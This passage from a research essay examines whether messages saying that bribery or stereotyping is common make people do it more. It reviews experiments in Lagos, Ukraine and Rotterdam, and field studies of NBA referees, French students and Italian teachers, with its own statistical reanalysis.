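The messages about religious leaders and the government's successes raise the possibility that people bribe more after any reminder that bribery exists, whatever else the message contains. If so, the wording of prevalence messages may not be to blame, and campaigners couldn't fix the problem by leaving out the statistics.

The anti-corruption research centre U4's brief *Message misunderstood* leans towards this view. It counts three Lagos messages as having encouraged bribery, although the one about government success didn't reach even the lenient threshold that Cheeseman and Peiffer used. It also reports that four of the five messages made people less likely to agree that taxes should be paid. Peiffer's earlier survey of 1,000 people in Jakarta points the same way. According to Cheeseman and Peiffer's summary, she tested four quite different messages, including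 one written to get citizens involved, and all four made people more worried about corruption and less confident that ordinary people could easily join the fight against it.

The game results fit a weaker version of the idea better. If merely mentioning corruption did all the harm, the five messages should have had the same effect apart from chance. By a rough calculation from the table, differences this large would arise by chance only two or three times in a hundred. The message about widespread corruption did 15 points worse than the one about taxes, although both discussed corruption for a whole paragraph. So the content of a message probably matters, even if a message can do harm without saying that corruption is common.

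The procedure gives another reason to doubt that merely mentioning corruption explains the result. Before the game, interviewers asked everyone, including the people who got no message, how widespread corruption was and whether most people they knew paid bribes. The game itself also used the word "bribe". The no-message group had therefore been reminded of bribery before they made their choice, so any harm from the reminder alone would not show up in the comparison. The table shows the effect of adding a paragraph to that reminder. To measure the effect of the reminder alone, researchers would need a group who played the game without first hearing about corruption, preferably with a more neutral name for the bribe.

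The messages about religious leaders and government success may also have implied that corruption was common, because clerics of several faiths don't usually denounce a rare problem and governments don't usually boast of fighting one. The Lagos study can't separate the effect of reminding people of corruption from the effect of implying that it is common, and the two are hard to separate in ordinary speech too.

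Results elsewhere are mixed. In Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, Peiffer and Walton gave more than 1,500 people messages about corruption. The message stressing how pervasive it was had no significant effect on attitudes to reporting it, while one that called corruption a local issue made those attitudes more favourable. The largest challenge comes from three experiments that Erlich and Gans-Morse ran in Ukraine between 2017 and 2021 and reported in *Can Norm-Based Information Campaigns Reduce Corruption?* (2023). One used a nationally representative survey, one took place in a laboratory with law students, and one used people recruited through Facebook. They registered their plans in advance and looked specifically for backfire. The Facebook study crossed messages that corruption was rising or falling with a moral appeal to fight it. They found no sign that any message made people more willing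 to bribe, even among groups that others had thought susceptible.

I don't think the Ukraine results refute the Lagos result, since the Ukraine messages described trends rather than levels and the audiences were different. But three registered experiments that found no backfire should lower confidence in a single unregistered experiment that found one.

### Announcing that bribery is in decline

If news that bribery is common or growing encourages it, news of a decline might discourage it. In *Social norms of corruption in the field*, Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022) tested this by putting up posters about a decline throughout a medium-sized South African town. Before, during and after the campaign, they brought in a mobile laboratory, where a total of 311 local people could earn money in tasks that measured their willingness to bribe and their beliefs about what others did. The researchers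 had predicted that the posters would help, and they report results in line with that.

Cheeseman and Peiffer nevertheless cite the same study as one in which messages failed to influence willingness to bribe. Erlich and Gans-Morse list it among the successes, which agrees better with the researchers' conclusion that posters "can help to reduce bribery". The design leaves some room for doubt, because it compares periods in one town, with no poster-free town for comparison. Anything else that changed in those weeks could have contributed to the result. The sample was also small, with only about a hundred people in each period if the numbers were even.

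In Ukraine, messages that corruption was falling, combined with the moral appeal, had relatively large and lasting effects, but only on people who believed them. These believers tended to be young, female and generally easier to persuade. Belief was not randomly assigned, so these traits may explain part of the difference. Where bribery is endemic, most people will doubt, often correctly, that it is disappearing, which limits how far campaigners can use this approach.

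### From the game to the police stop

The Costa Rican interviews measured what people said they would do, and the games in Lagos and South Africa measured what they did with small sums of money. None of the three studies observed anyone at a real police stop or government office. Cheeseman and Peiffer point out that 41% of their players who received no message paid a bribe, and that 44% of Nigerians in one survey had paid one in the previous year. The similarity is only slightly reassuring, because the first figure describes a single choice and the second covers a year of encounters with officials.

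They suspect that the game understates people's willingness to bribe, because players were told that a stranger would lose $5, whereas a driver who pays off a policeman may not think of anyone as the victim. Apart from this difference in the level of bribery, the effect of a message could also be larger or smaller in real life than in the game. Players heard the message and made their choice in the same interview, while someone who passes a billboard may not meet a corrupt official for weeks. At a real roadblock, a driver's fear of delay or a fine may also matter far more than a message read earlier.

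Publicity about corruption has changed behavior outside such studies. Corbacho and colleagues cite research from Brazil, where mayors lost votes after published audits revealed they were corrupt. Unlike a statement that corruption is everywhere, these audits named particular politicians whom voters could act against. Such publicity can still discourage voting. When researchers in Mexico distributed information about corrupt incumbents, turnout fell along with support for the incumbents.

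## The message that everyone stereotypes, 2015 to 2021

People often stereotype without meaning to, whereas they know when they are bribing a police officer. Hearing that stereotyping is common could therefore do more good than hearing that bribery is common, because the hearer may not have realised that she stereotypes. In the 2000s, psychologists published a good deal of research on unconscious bias, and journalists reported that most people have it. WAPPP Wire's *Social Norms and Stereotypes* (2013), a post on a Harvard blog about women and public policy, quotes a 2005 cover of the *Washington Post Magazine*. According to the cover, many Americans believed they were not prejudiced, but a new test gave "powerful evidence" that most of them were.

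Duguid and Thomas-Hunt suspected that hearing that stereotyping is common makes people less careful. *Condoning stereotyping* reports six experiments (1a, 1b, 1c, 2, 3 and 4). In each, some participants read that the vast majority of people have stereotypical preconceptions (the high-prevalence message), and others read that very few do. In Studies 3 and 4, another group read that the vast majority of people try to overcome their preconceptions (the effort message). The table lists the comparisons from the paper's abstract. In all of them, people who had read the high-prevalence message stereotyped more.

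| Study | What participants did | Groups that stereotyped less than the high-prevalence group |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b, 1c | Rated women, older people or obese people on stereotypical traits | Low prevalence |
| 2 | Described an older person's typical day | Low prevalence, no message |
| 3 | Judged a job candidate who broke with a stereotype | Low prevalence, no message, effort message |
| 4 | Competed against an opponent in a negotiation | Low prevalence, effort message |

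Only Studies 2 and 3 compare the high-prevalence message with no message. Jarrett writes that participants in the first three experiments also gave more stereotypical ratings than people who had read nothing. He may have merged those experiments with Study 2, since Duguid and Thomas-Hunt are unlikely to have omitted such a helpful result from their abstract.

### Ratings of a group and a story about one person

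In the first experiments, the stereotypical traits for women were warmth, devotion to family and a lack of interest in a career. Participants who had read that stereotyping was common rated women as more family-oriented and less career-oriented than those who had read that it was rare. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, people can't usually change their sex or avoid growing old, but they can sometimes change their weight. The message had a similar effect for all three target groups, so the effect probably doesn't depend on whether participants blamed the group for the characteristic.

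Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a good objection in a thread called *saying everyone is biased may create bias*. If women are on average somewhat more family-oriented than men, a more stereotypical rating could be more accurate. The researchers would have needed to compare the ratings with the truth to show that people had become more mistaken.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't explain why the ratings changed, since the message contained no facts about women. Perhaps participants already believed the stereotype and had been understating it out of politeness, in which case the message changed what they were willing to say but not what they believed. Or they may have taken the stereotype's popularity as evidence that it was partly true. Neither explanation requires the ratings to have become less accurate, but both would disappoint a trainer who hoped to make people more careful.

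In Study 2, participants wrote an account of an older person's typical day, and the researchers measured how clichéd it was. The purpose of this task is harder to guess than that of a list of traits, so participants had less chance to adjust their answers. Those who had read that everyone stereotypes wrote more clichéd accounts than those who had read nothing.

Jarrett adds that people who had read that stereotyping was rare wrote the least clichéd accounts. Conformity would produce this order if most people had assumed that stereotyping was fairly common but not nearly universal. If reading that stereotyping was common gave people an excuse to do it, that would explain why they did worse than the group that read nothing, but not why the low-prevalence group did better. However, Duguid and Thomas-Hunt do not claim in their abstract that the low-prevalence group differed reliably from the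 group that read nothing, so the order of the groups isn't strong evidence for conformity.

### A candidate who asks for more money

In Study 3, working professionals made a hiring judgement after reading the transcript of a job interview, which ended with the candidate asking for higher pay and a nonstandard bonus. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, and Adam Grant, who teaches management at Wharton, write in *How You're Making Bias Worse* (2015) that the researchers described the candidate as a woman to some readers and as a man to others. People may hold hard bargaining against a woman because it departs from the stereotype that women are warm and accommodating.

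According to Sandberg and Grant, managers who had read that stereotyping was common were 28% less interested in hiring the woman and found her 27% less likeable. The message did not change their judgements of the man.

Another suggestion from the LessWrong thread was that "stereotype" is an unpleasant word, and people who have just read something bad about humanity may become harsher towards everybody. The message should then have hurt the man's chances too, so the finding about him is some evidence against this explanation. The evidence would be stronger with a direct test of whether the message hurt the woman more than the man, and with a comparison group who read about some other common fault, much as some Costa Ricans saw a flyer about assaults.

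Commenters also argued about whether knowing a candidate's sex is useful to an employer who already has detailed facts about her. One said that the facts make group averages irrelevant, and another said that a sensible employer would use both. This disagreement hardly matters for Study 3, because managers in every group read the same interview. The message gave them no new information about the candidate, so it gave them no good reason to think less of her.

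The effort message did better than the high-prevalence message, but accounts differ on whether it also did better than no message, which is what a trainer needs to know. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's abstract reports only that people who read the high-prevalence message were less willing to work with the candidate than people who read the effort message. Jarrett writes that men who read the effort message were fairer than men who read nothing. Sandberg and Grant say that discrimination "vanished", and that managers became 28% more interested in working with the woman and found her 25% more likeable.

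The baseline for these increases is unclear. Suppose that interest in the woman averaged 100 among managers who read nothing, and that the high-prevalence message lowered it by 28%, to 72. If managers who read the effort message were 28% more interested than the high-prevalence group, their average was 72 × 1.28, or about 92. The effort message would then have reversed most of the fall, but saying nothing would have been slightly better. If they were 28% more interested than managers who read nothing, their average was 128, and the effort message was better than saying nothing. Jarrett's account fits the higher figure better. The baseline for the original fall is also uncertain, because Sandberg and Grant may have calculated it from the low-prevalence group.

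A percentage change in a rating is also a poor measure of effect size. On a scale from 1 to 7, a fall from 5 to 3.6 is 28%. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the same answers would fall from 4 to 2.6, or 35%. We can't convert either figure to Cohen's *d* without knowing how much individual ratings varied.

Another reason not to rely heavily on Sandberg and Grant's numbers is that they misreport the Petrified Forest experiment. They give the theft rate with the sign about "many past visitors" as 5%, but the published figure was 7.92%.

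### Men and women negotiating over a car

Study 4 is probably the experiment that Thomas-Hunt presented at a Harvard seminar in 2013, before publication. WAPPP Wire describes men and women negotiating the sale of a car in pairs. In such a negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the seller would accept $8,000 and the buyer would pay $10,000, they have $2,000 to divide, and a price of $9,500 gives the seller three-quarters of it. (These prices are invented.)

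Before negotiating, the men read one of three messages: that most people stereotype, that very few do, or that most people actively try to overcome their biases. The messages did not mention women or negotiation, and the women did not know about them. Men who had read that most people stereotype took a larger share of the value than men in either of the other groups, and their opponents rated them as more assertive.

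The share of the value is a better measure than a rating scale in one respect, because it depended on what the men did to someone else, and the women couldn't have been trying to confirm the researchers' theory. The women's ratings of the men's assertiveness add less, because the women gave them after the negotiation, when each knew whether she had got a bad price. Someone who has just lost money may well remember her opponent as pushy.

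Study 4 had no group of men who read nothing, so it can't show that the effort message is better than no message. The experiment that WAPPP Wire describes also didn't pair men with other men, so it doesn't establish whether the high-prevalence message made men exploit a stereotype of women as weak negotiators or bargain harder against anyone.

### Telling people not to stereotype

Trainers who say that everyone stereotypes usually add that people should try not to, and Duguid and Thomas-Hunt tested this combination as well. All the men in the car negotiation read an instruction to avoid stereotyping, and those who had also read that most people stereotype still bargained harder than those who had not. Sandberg and Grant report the same result for ratings of women. In *Do norms unintentionally increase stereotypical expressions?*, van Andel, Born and colleagues (2021) also say that the instruction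 did not affect the earlier findings. They included it in their own study, with the wording "You should actively try to avoid thinking about others in such a manner."

The admonition may still have reduced stereotyping after both messages. For example, people might score 5 for stereotyping after a high-prevalence message and 4 after a low-prevalence one without the admonition, but 4 and 3 with it. The gap between the messages would be the same, but people would stereotype less after both. To measure the admonition's effect, researchers would have to give the same prevalence message to two groups and the admonition to only one. The results suggest that adding it won't remove the difference between the messages, perhaps because people don't learn what others approve of from a researcher's order.

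Grant had more success with a sentence of his own. He showed his business students figures on how few women hold major leadership roles, and over the next five months the share of women applying for such roles on campus didn't change. The following year he showed the same figures and added, "I don't ever want to see this happen again." Applications from women rose 65% from the previous year. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two years had different students and other things on campus could have changed between them. Students may also care more about their own professor's disapproval than about a line of text from a stranger.

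### Why the effort message might work

The effort message implies that stereotyping is common, since the vast majority of people can't "try to overcome their stereotypic preconceptions" unless they have some. If believing that a bias is widespread were enough to make people show it more, this message should have done harm too. But in Studies 3 and 4 it did better than the high-prevalence message. Hearing how others handle a bias may therefore matter more than hearing how many have it.

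Jarrett sees this as conformity having a good effect, because readers copied the effort instead of the stereotyping. But the two messages differ in more than their claims about what most people do. In the wording van Andel and colleagues used, the high-prevalence message also states that preconceptions "consistently" bias people's judgements. A reader could easily conclude that resistance is hopeless, whereas the effort message suggests that people can do something about their bias. Van Andel and colleagues cite research in which describing bias as unconscious made people feel less responsible for reducing it. To separate the effects of a sense of control from those of conformity, an experiment would need a message that people can overcome their stereotypes, with no claim about how many try.

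The comparison between high and low prevalence is cleaner because only the opening words differ in the Rotterdam wording. But the low-prevalence message is false, which is a drawback for trainers. Jarrett rejects that message as misleading, and he also calls not mentioning stereotyping at all defeatist.

The effort message may not be true either. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called the proposed solution a little white lie. In the Darden article, Thomas-Hunt argues that people should hear how many others are working against their biases. But she also says that bias operates outside people's awareness, that managers are already busy, and that fighting bias alone would take "full-time concentration", which she calls unrealistic. If she is right about that, the vast majority of people probably aren't actively fighting their biases. A trainer could more safely say that most people want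 to be fair, but neither experiment tested that message.

Thomas-Hunt's practical advice to companies hardly depends on a message about stereotyping. She recommends asking every candidate the same questions about specific skills and having managers regularly write notes on each employee's performance, so that they have less room to rely on impressions.

### The Rotterdam trials

All six experiments in *Condoning stereotyping* came out as predicted, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If an effect is real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, all six will succeed only about a quarter of the time. When every study in an article succeeds, either the studies were unusually powerful, the team was lucky, or some less successful results went unpublished. The best way to find out is for other researchers to try to replicate the experiments.

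Van Andel and colleagues made one at Erasmus MC, a medical school in Rotterdam where about 30% of the students belong to an ethnic minority. Doctors there grade students partly on impressions from the workplace, so stereotyping could affect a student's career. The researchers first asked 52 people at a medical education conference which stereotypes existed about East Asian and native Dutch students. They then ran two randomised trials, one with 158 teachers and students and the other with 123.

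Each participant saw a photograph of a female medical student in a white coat. She was East Asian in the larger trial and native Dutch in the smaller one. The researchers said they were studying how well people can guess details of someone's life from a picture. Some participants read that the vast majority of people have stereotypical preconceptions, some read that very few do, and the rest read no message. Both messages ended with the admonition. All participants then rated the student on several traits from 1 to 7 and wrote about a typical day in her life. Those who had been given a message read it again before writing. Two raters scored the accounts for stereotypes without knowing which message the participant had read or which student was in the photograph.

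The messages had no detectable effect. For the trait ratings of the East Asian student, the test across all three groups gave *F*(2, 155) = 0.39 and *p* = 0.68, so differences at least this large would arise about two-thirds of the time if the messages did nothing. The results for the written accounts and for the native Dutch student weren't significant either.

Participants did stereotype in places. One wrote that the East Asian student couldn't answer a supervisor's question and ended the day sad and worried. Another wrote that the Dutch student looked capable and would soon be working independently. Van Andel and colleagues conclude that anti-bias interventions "do not unintentionally increase stereotypes" by telling people how common stereotyping is.

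### What the null result rules out

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. A confidence interval helps to separate these possibilities, and we can calculate it from the averages that van Andel and colleagues published. On their scale, a higher number means a more stereotypical rating. The 56 people who read the high-prevalence message gave the East Asian student an average of 3.07, and the 43 who read the low-prevalence message gave her 2.97. Individual ratings in these groups had a standard deviation of about 0.64, so

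*d* = (3.07 − 2.97) / 0.64 ≈ 0.15

The standard error of *d* is roughly √(1/56 + 1/43), or 0.20. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.24 to 0.55. At the upper end, there would be about a 65% chance that someone who read the high-prevalence message would give a more stereotypical rating than someone who read the low-prevalence message, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Many psychologists would call that a moderate effect. At the lower end, the high-prevalence message would slightly reduce stereotyping.

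The table gives the same calculation for all four measures and compares the high-prevalence message with no message. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

| Student and measure | High against low prevalence, *d* (95% interval) | High prevalence against no message, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian, trait ratings | 0.15 (−0.24 to 0.55) | −0.04 (−0.41 to 0.32) |
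| East Asian, written accounts | 0.12 (−0.29 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.57 to 0.17) |
| Native Dutch, trait ratings | −0.11 (−0.53 to 0.30) | −0.41 (−0.86 to 0.03) |
| Native Dutch, written accounts | 0.20 (−0.22 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.62 to 0.27) |

The comparison of high with low prevalence isolates the claim about prevalence, since both groups read the admonition. Every interval for this comparison includes zero and extends to a positive effect of at least 0.30. The effect of 0.15 for the East Asian student is close to the average of 0.14 that Papakonstantinou and colleagues found for health messages before correcting for publication bias. A study would need around 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With groups of 56 and 43, this study had about an 11% chance.

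The researchers aimed for at least 128 people in each trial, which they believed was enough to detect a medium effect across three groups. The standard formula gives 128 for two groups and about 159 for three. The East Asian trial had almost exactly 159 people, but the Dutch one had far fewer.

Combining the two trials narrows the intervals. The pooled effect of the high-prevalence message, compared with the low-prevalence one, is 0.03 for trait ratings (interval −0.26 to 0.32) and 0.16 for the written accounts (−0.13 to 0.45). These results are evidence against a large effect, but an effect big enough to matter to a medical school is still possible. Pooling assumes that a message would affect negative stereotypes of a minority and positive stereotypes of a majority in the same way, which may be wrong.

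The comparison with no message is more favourable to van Andel and colleagues. On all four measures, the people who had read nothing gave the most stereotypical responses. Pooled across the trials, the high-prevalence message lowered stereotyping by 0.19 on both kinds of measure (interval −0.47 to 0.09 for each), which makes a substantial backfire in this setting unlikely. But the people who read the message got an admonition as well as the claim about prevalence. If the admonition reduced stereotyping and the claim increased it, the two effects could have partly cancelled out. That may not matter to a trainer who always uses both, but the comparison doesn't establish that the claim about prevalence is harmless by itself.

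The researchers' conclusion about anti-bias interventions in general is therefore too strong. They tested two short messages at one medical school, and the result of their most direct test of prevalence is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

They also conclude that stereotyping depended on people's own preferences and perceptions, not on the norm in the message. Their main evidence is that participants who scored higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours some groups ranking above others, gave the East Asian student more stereotypical ratings. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because participants one standard deviation higher on this measure gave ratings only about 0.16 points higher, while the difference between the two messages was 0.10 points. The link to social dominance was easier to detect because the researchers could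 use nearly the whole sample to estimate it. It didn't appear in the written accounts.

### Why the two sets of results might differ

The Rotterdam trials differed from Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's experiments, which studied stereotypes of women, older people and obese people. In the first three of those experiments, participants rated a whole group. Van Andel and colleagues studied ethnic stereotypes and showed participants a photograph of one individual. Medical teachers and students may also be more practised than most people at not saying what they think about ethnicity.

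The trait ratings may not have measured stereotyping very well. The researchers counted low ratings for assertiveness, communication skills, intelligence and knowledge of Dutch hospital culture as stereotypes of the East Asian student. A participant who saw her as clever but timid would have scored as less stereotypical on intelligence and more stereotypical on assertiveness, and the two would have partly cancelled out in the average. The four ratings weren't very consistent with each other. Their reliability was 0.67 out of a possible 1, which the researchers call minimally acceptable. The average score of 3.05 was below the midpoint of 4, so most participants gave her fairly good ratings.

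Van Andel and colleagues also report that 39.1% of the ratings of the East Asian student were highly negative, between 5 and 7. That can't be right for scores with an average of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 0.69. They may have counted the scores before reversing them, in which case those ratings were favourable.

The researchers also suggest that they found no effect because their message was about "people" when it should have been about doctors. A doctor may not care much what people in general do, just as villagers in the Indian sanitation research ignored their neighbours. But Duguid and Thomas-Hunt also used a message about people in general and found an effect, so this would explain the difference only if medical staff identify with "people" less than the earlier participants did.

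The written task in the Rotterdam trials involved two different students, so raters could score each account without knowing whom it described. This was an advantage over Study 2, where raters knew that every account was about an older person. Knowing this might have led them to see more stereotypes overall, but it wouldn't have created a difference between the messages as long as they didn't know which message each writer had read.

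Neither team studied people whose decisions had real consequences for the person they were judging, as later field studies of referees and teachers did. The Rotterdam trials appear to be the only published attempt to replicate any of the six experiments, although there may be a less visible one. They covered only the rating and writing tasks, so the findings on hiring and negotiation, and all the experimental evidence for the effort message, still come only from Duguid and Thomas-Hunt.

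## Field studies of referees, students and teachers, 2018 to 2024

Researchers have studied what referees, students and teachers did after learning about bias. In each case the bias seems to have shrunk, although Duguid and Thomas-Hunt had found more stereotyping among people who read that it was common. Someone gains or loses when a referee calls a foul, a student rates a teacher or a teacher marks a pupil, but not when a participant in an experiment rates women as a group on a list of traits.

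### Basketball referees and the headlines of May 2007

In 2007 the economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers released a study of the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main US professional league. Using games from the 1991 to 2002 seasons, they found that players were called for more fouls when the referees were of a different race. In May the study was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Television networks and talk radio covered it, and LeBron James, Kobe Bryant and the league's commissioner all commented, so nearly all referees probably heard about it.

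Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, treated this publicity as a natural experiment. They used photographs to class every player and referee as black or not black. They then estimated how many more fouls a game's three referees called on a player when all three were from the other group than when all three were from his own. They controlled for differences between individual players and between individual referees, so that a rough player or a strict referee wouldn't be counted as evidence of racial bias.

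The table gives the estimates from a 2014 version of the paper by Pope and colleagues. A full game lasts 48 minutes, and each year is when a season began.

| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes under a crew of the other race | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 (before the coverage) | 0.230 | 0.093 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
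| 2007–2010 (after the coverage) | −0.0002 | 0.089 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The middle row shows new data from before the publicity. These data make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke, and they show no sign that the bias was already fading.

Before the coverage, the bias amounted to about 5% of the fouls an average player got. For someone who played 32 minutes a game, that was one extra foul every six or seven games under a crew of the other race. No referee could have noticed this in himself, so referees probably learned something new from the coverage.

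The estimate for the later seasons is almost exactly zero, but its interval reaches 0.17, nearly as much as the bias in the original study. The main comparison is between the middle row and the last one, a change of 0.230 fouls with a standard error of 0.130, which gives a *p* of about 0.08. Pope and colleagues call this change statistically significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. A rough calculation comparing the later seasons with both earlier periods together gives a fall of 0.20 and a *p* of about 0.06. The researchers also mention an unpublished year-by-year analysis that found a break in 2007. The bias probably fell, but the data are not strong enough to show that it "disappeared", as the abstract says.

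In games without a white referee, white players got a raw average of 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players before the coverage and 0.48 more after it. In games with three white referees, the difference hardly changed, going from 0.44 to 0.47. Crews without a white referee handled only a small share of games, and Pope and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these figures.

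### Who or what changed in the NBA?

Replacing the most biased referees could have reduced the league's overall bias without any referee changing his behavior, so Pope and colleagues checked whether this had happened. Of the 66 referees who worked at least 100 games in 2003–2006, eleven stopped or cut back sharply afterwards, and they had been no more biased than their colleagues. Twelve new referees were no less biased than the rest.

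The league could also have mixed its crews racially. In the original data, most of the bias arose when all three referees were of the same race, so including one black referee would have removed much of it. The share of mixed crews rose in 2006 and 2007, but then drifted down again and averaged around 73%. League administrators also told the researchers by telephone that they hadn't discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. This is weaker evidence than the other two checks, because a league that had quietly acted on an accusation of racial bias might not want to admit it.

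A change in the players' behavior is harder to rule out, since they read the news too. A white player who learns that black referees call more fouls on him may defend more cautiously in front of them, and his fouls will fall even if the referees' standards stay the same. The data include only the fouls that referees called, so they can't separate changes in play from changes in refereeing.

In the 2014 version, Pope and colleagues thought it most likely that referees had become aware of their own bias and corrected it. In the published abstract, they list voluntary changes by referees, adjustments by players and institutional pressure on referees, and don't say which is most likely. They also call the result "a new kind of Hawthorne effect", meaning that people behave differently because they know someone is observing them. Brookings' *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, a web summary of the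 2014 version, gives only the explanation that referees corrected their own bias.

The study has no control group because the news reached referees throughout the NBA, so anything else that changed in 2007 could have contributed. Something else evidently did change, because fouls in general fell from 4.43 to 4.17 per 48 minutes, under crews of every racial mix. In July of that year, two months after the headlines, news also broke that the FBI was investigating an NBA referee, Tim Donaghy, over bets on games. Every referee in the league then had another reason to expect scrutiny of their calls. Foul records from a similar league unaffected by either story would have helped to separate these influences.

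### Two emails to French students

The experiment in *Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) included campuses that received no message. It is also the closest field test of what happens when someone asks people not to show a bias and adds evidence that it is common.

The study took place in autumn 2015 at a French university with seven campuses in different cities. About 1,570 first-year students had to rate their seminar teachers online, anonymously, on a scale from "insufficient" to "excellent". Earlier research at the Paris campus had found that male students in particular rated male teachers higher. Yet students with female teachers did just as well in the final exams, which were marked by someone other than their own teacher.

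About a week into the three-week rating period, the university's gender equality officer sent out two different emails. On three campuses with 525 students, the email asked them to judge only the quality of the teaching and to ignore the teacher's gender, age and ethnicity. On two campuses with 788 students, the email made the same request after setting out the evidence from their own university. At typical grades, a woman had a 30% chance of an "excellent" rating from students of either sex. A man had a 33% chance from female students and a 42% chance from male students. The other two campuses, with about 250 students, got no email.

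About a fifth of the ratings had come in before the emails were sent, so Boring and Philippe could measure how ratings changed afterwards on each group of campuses and subtract the change on the campuses that received no email. The table shows the results in points on the four-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Email | Effect on women's ratings | Effect on men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
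| Request only | 0.13 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.10) |
| Request with evidence of bias | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.04 (0.09) |

The email with evidence raised female teachers' ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and barely changed male teachers' ratings. Most of the increase came from male students, whose average rating of female teachers rose from 2.89 to 3.20, compared with 3.32 for male teachers. The overall gap between male and female teachers' ratings on those campuses fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

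The request alone had no significant effect, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in women's ratings to a rise of 0.35. When the researchers compared the two emails directly, the difference in women's ratings was not quite significant (*p* = 0.075), but the difference in how far women gained on men was (*p* = 0.03). So the evidence probably added something to the request, though a plain request may also have some effect.

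Male students marked women down less after reading the email, whereas conforming to what they read would have meant marking them down further. One reason may be that the email gave the size of an average difference and did not claim that the vast majority of students were biased. Unlike a bare statement that everybody stereotypes, it also gave students a reason to regard the lower ratings as mistaken, since the women's students had learned just as much.

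### What the random half showed

On each campus that got an email, the officer sent it to a random half of the students. Comparing the two halves should be the cleanest test in the study, because they shared the same teachers, city and term. On the campuses with the evidence email, women's ratings rose by 0.26 points among students who received it and by 0.35 among those who didn't, so this comparison shows no benefit from receiving the email.

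Boring and Philippe think the students who received the email told the others. One student later recalled a long debate among friends, and a feminist group posted the study on Facebook. The ratings given by the other students also seem to have risen slightly later, as they would if the news had to spread, though the researchers call this evidence weak. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the email had a larger effect than the number of recipients suggests. But it would also mean the whole result depends on comparing a few campuses with a few others, and some other event in Paris and Le Havre that autumn could have produced the same pattern.

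Some of their checks make this less likely. The effect appeared on both campuses, and women's ratings had not improved in the same way on either campus the year before. It persisted in the spring, when students rated mostly different teachers in different courses. But only the campuses that got the evidence had a clear gender gap before the emails. They had more room to improve, and part of an unusually large early gap might have closed without any email.

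Besides containing a statistic, the email with evidence was much longer than the other, included a graph and singled out male students. No campus got the evidence without the request, so the experiment can't show what a prevalence message does alone.

*Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019) randomly assigned students in four large courses, two taught by women and two by men, to receive either the standard evaluation form or the same form with added language against gender bias. Students who saw the added language rated the female instructors significantly higher. Assigning students within each course avoids the problem of comparing campuses. However, the result concerns only two women, and because the study tested a single version of the wording, it can't show which part mattered.

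### Italian teachers learn their own scores

The referees and the French students were told about a group they belonged to, and each could still believe they were an exception. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) gave teachers information about themselves as individuals.

The researchers used the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words on a screen. In this version, teachers sorted Italian and immigrant names along with adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy". Teachers get a positive score if they are slower when immigrant names share a side of the screen with good adjectives than when those names share it with bad ones. Researchers conventionally call the association moderate or strong when the score is above 0.35, as it was for about two-thirds of the teachers in the main experiment.

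The test is noisy, and psychologists disagree about how well it predicts behaviour. Each teacher took it twice, once with male names and once with female names, and the two scores correlated at only 0.28. The feedback may therefore have been inaccurate for individual teachers, but the experiment can still show how teachers respond to it.

The main experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 middle schools in northern Italy during the winter of 2016–17. Alesina and colleagues offered all of them their test scores by email, and more than 80% accepted. In a randomly chosen half of the schools, the email arrived just before the teachers assigned their January grades. In the rest, it arrived within two weeks afterward, so those teachers served as the control group. Since everyone had taken the test, the comparison isolates the effect of learning the result. The researchers took the grades from official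 records, and the teachers didn't know the researchers had access to them.

On a scale from 3 to 10, teachers in the early group graded immigrant pupils about 0.20 points higher and Italian pupils about 0.15 points lower than teachers in the late group did. The gap between Italian and immigrant pupils was 0.35 points smaller in the early group (standard error 0.11), a reduction of about half from the late group's 0.70 points. In the late group, 22% of immigrant pupils had a failing grade, and the share was about 5 or 6 percentage points lower in the early group.

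The effect came mainly from teachers who had said that immigrants and Italians should have equal access to jobs. The estimated effect for the other teachers was close to zero. This fits Schmader and colleagues' account, in which people correct a bias only if they already want to be fair.

Some teachers may have corrected too much. A campaigner who checks only whether the gap shrinks would miss this. Much of the 0.70-point gap reflects real differences in performance. At the end of the year, when pupils also sit a standardised test, immigrants got grades only about 0.10 points lower than Italians with the same test score. Teachers grade more leniently then than in January, so Alesina and colleagues adjusted their estimated effect on immigrants' grades to the end-of-year pattern. This reduced it to 0.23 points, still more than twice the estimated bias. The 0.10 figure is rough, because the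 test doesn't capture everything a teacher may properly grade, such as oral work. But in a 2018 version of the paper, Alesina and colleagues reported that literature teachers had not been grading immigrants according to their stereotypes, and that they too raised immigrants' grades after learning their own scores.

### A personal score against "we all have biases"

The same team ran a second experiment online in early 2021, with different teachers. It is more relevant here because it compares personal feedback with a message that bias is common. All 179 teachers took the test. About half then got an email saying that, according to a large body of research, "we all have biases", and that teachers should keep theirs from affecting pupils. The others got the same message plus their own score. Three weeks later, the teachers graded ten short answers, to which the researchers had randomly attached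 immigrant or Italian names.

On average, the personal score made no difference to how teachers treated the two sets of names (estimate 0.02 points, interval −0.22 to 0.26). But this average combines two opposite effects. The table shows how many extra points teachers awarded to an answer with an immigrant name, calculated from the published estimates. A score of 0 means no association, and the average teacher in this group scored 0.7.

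| Teacher's test score | General message only | General message and own score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
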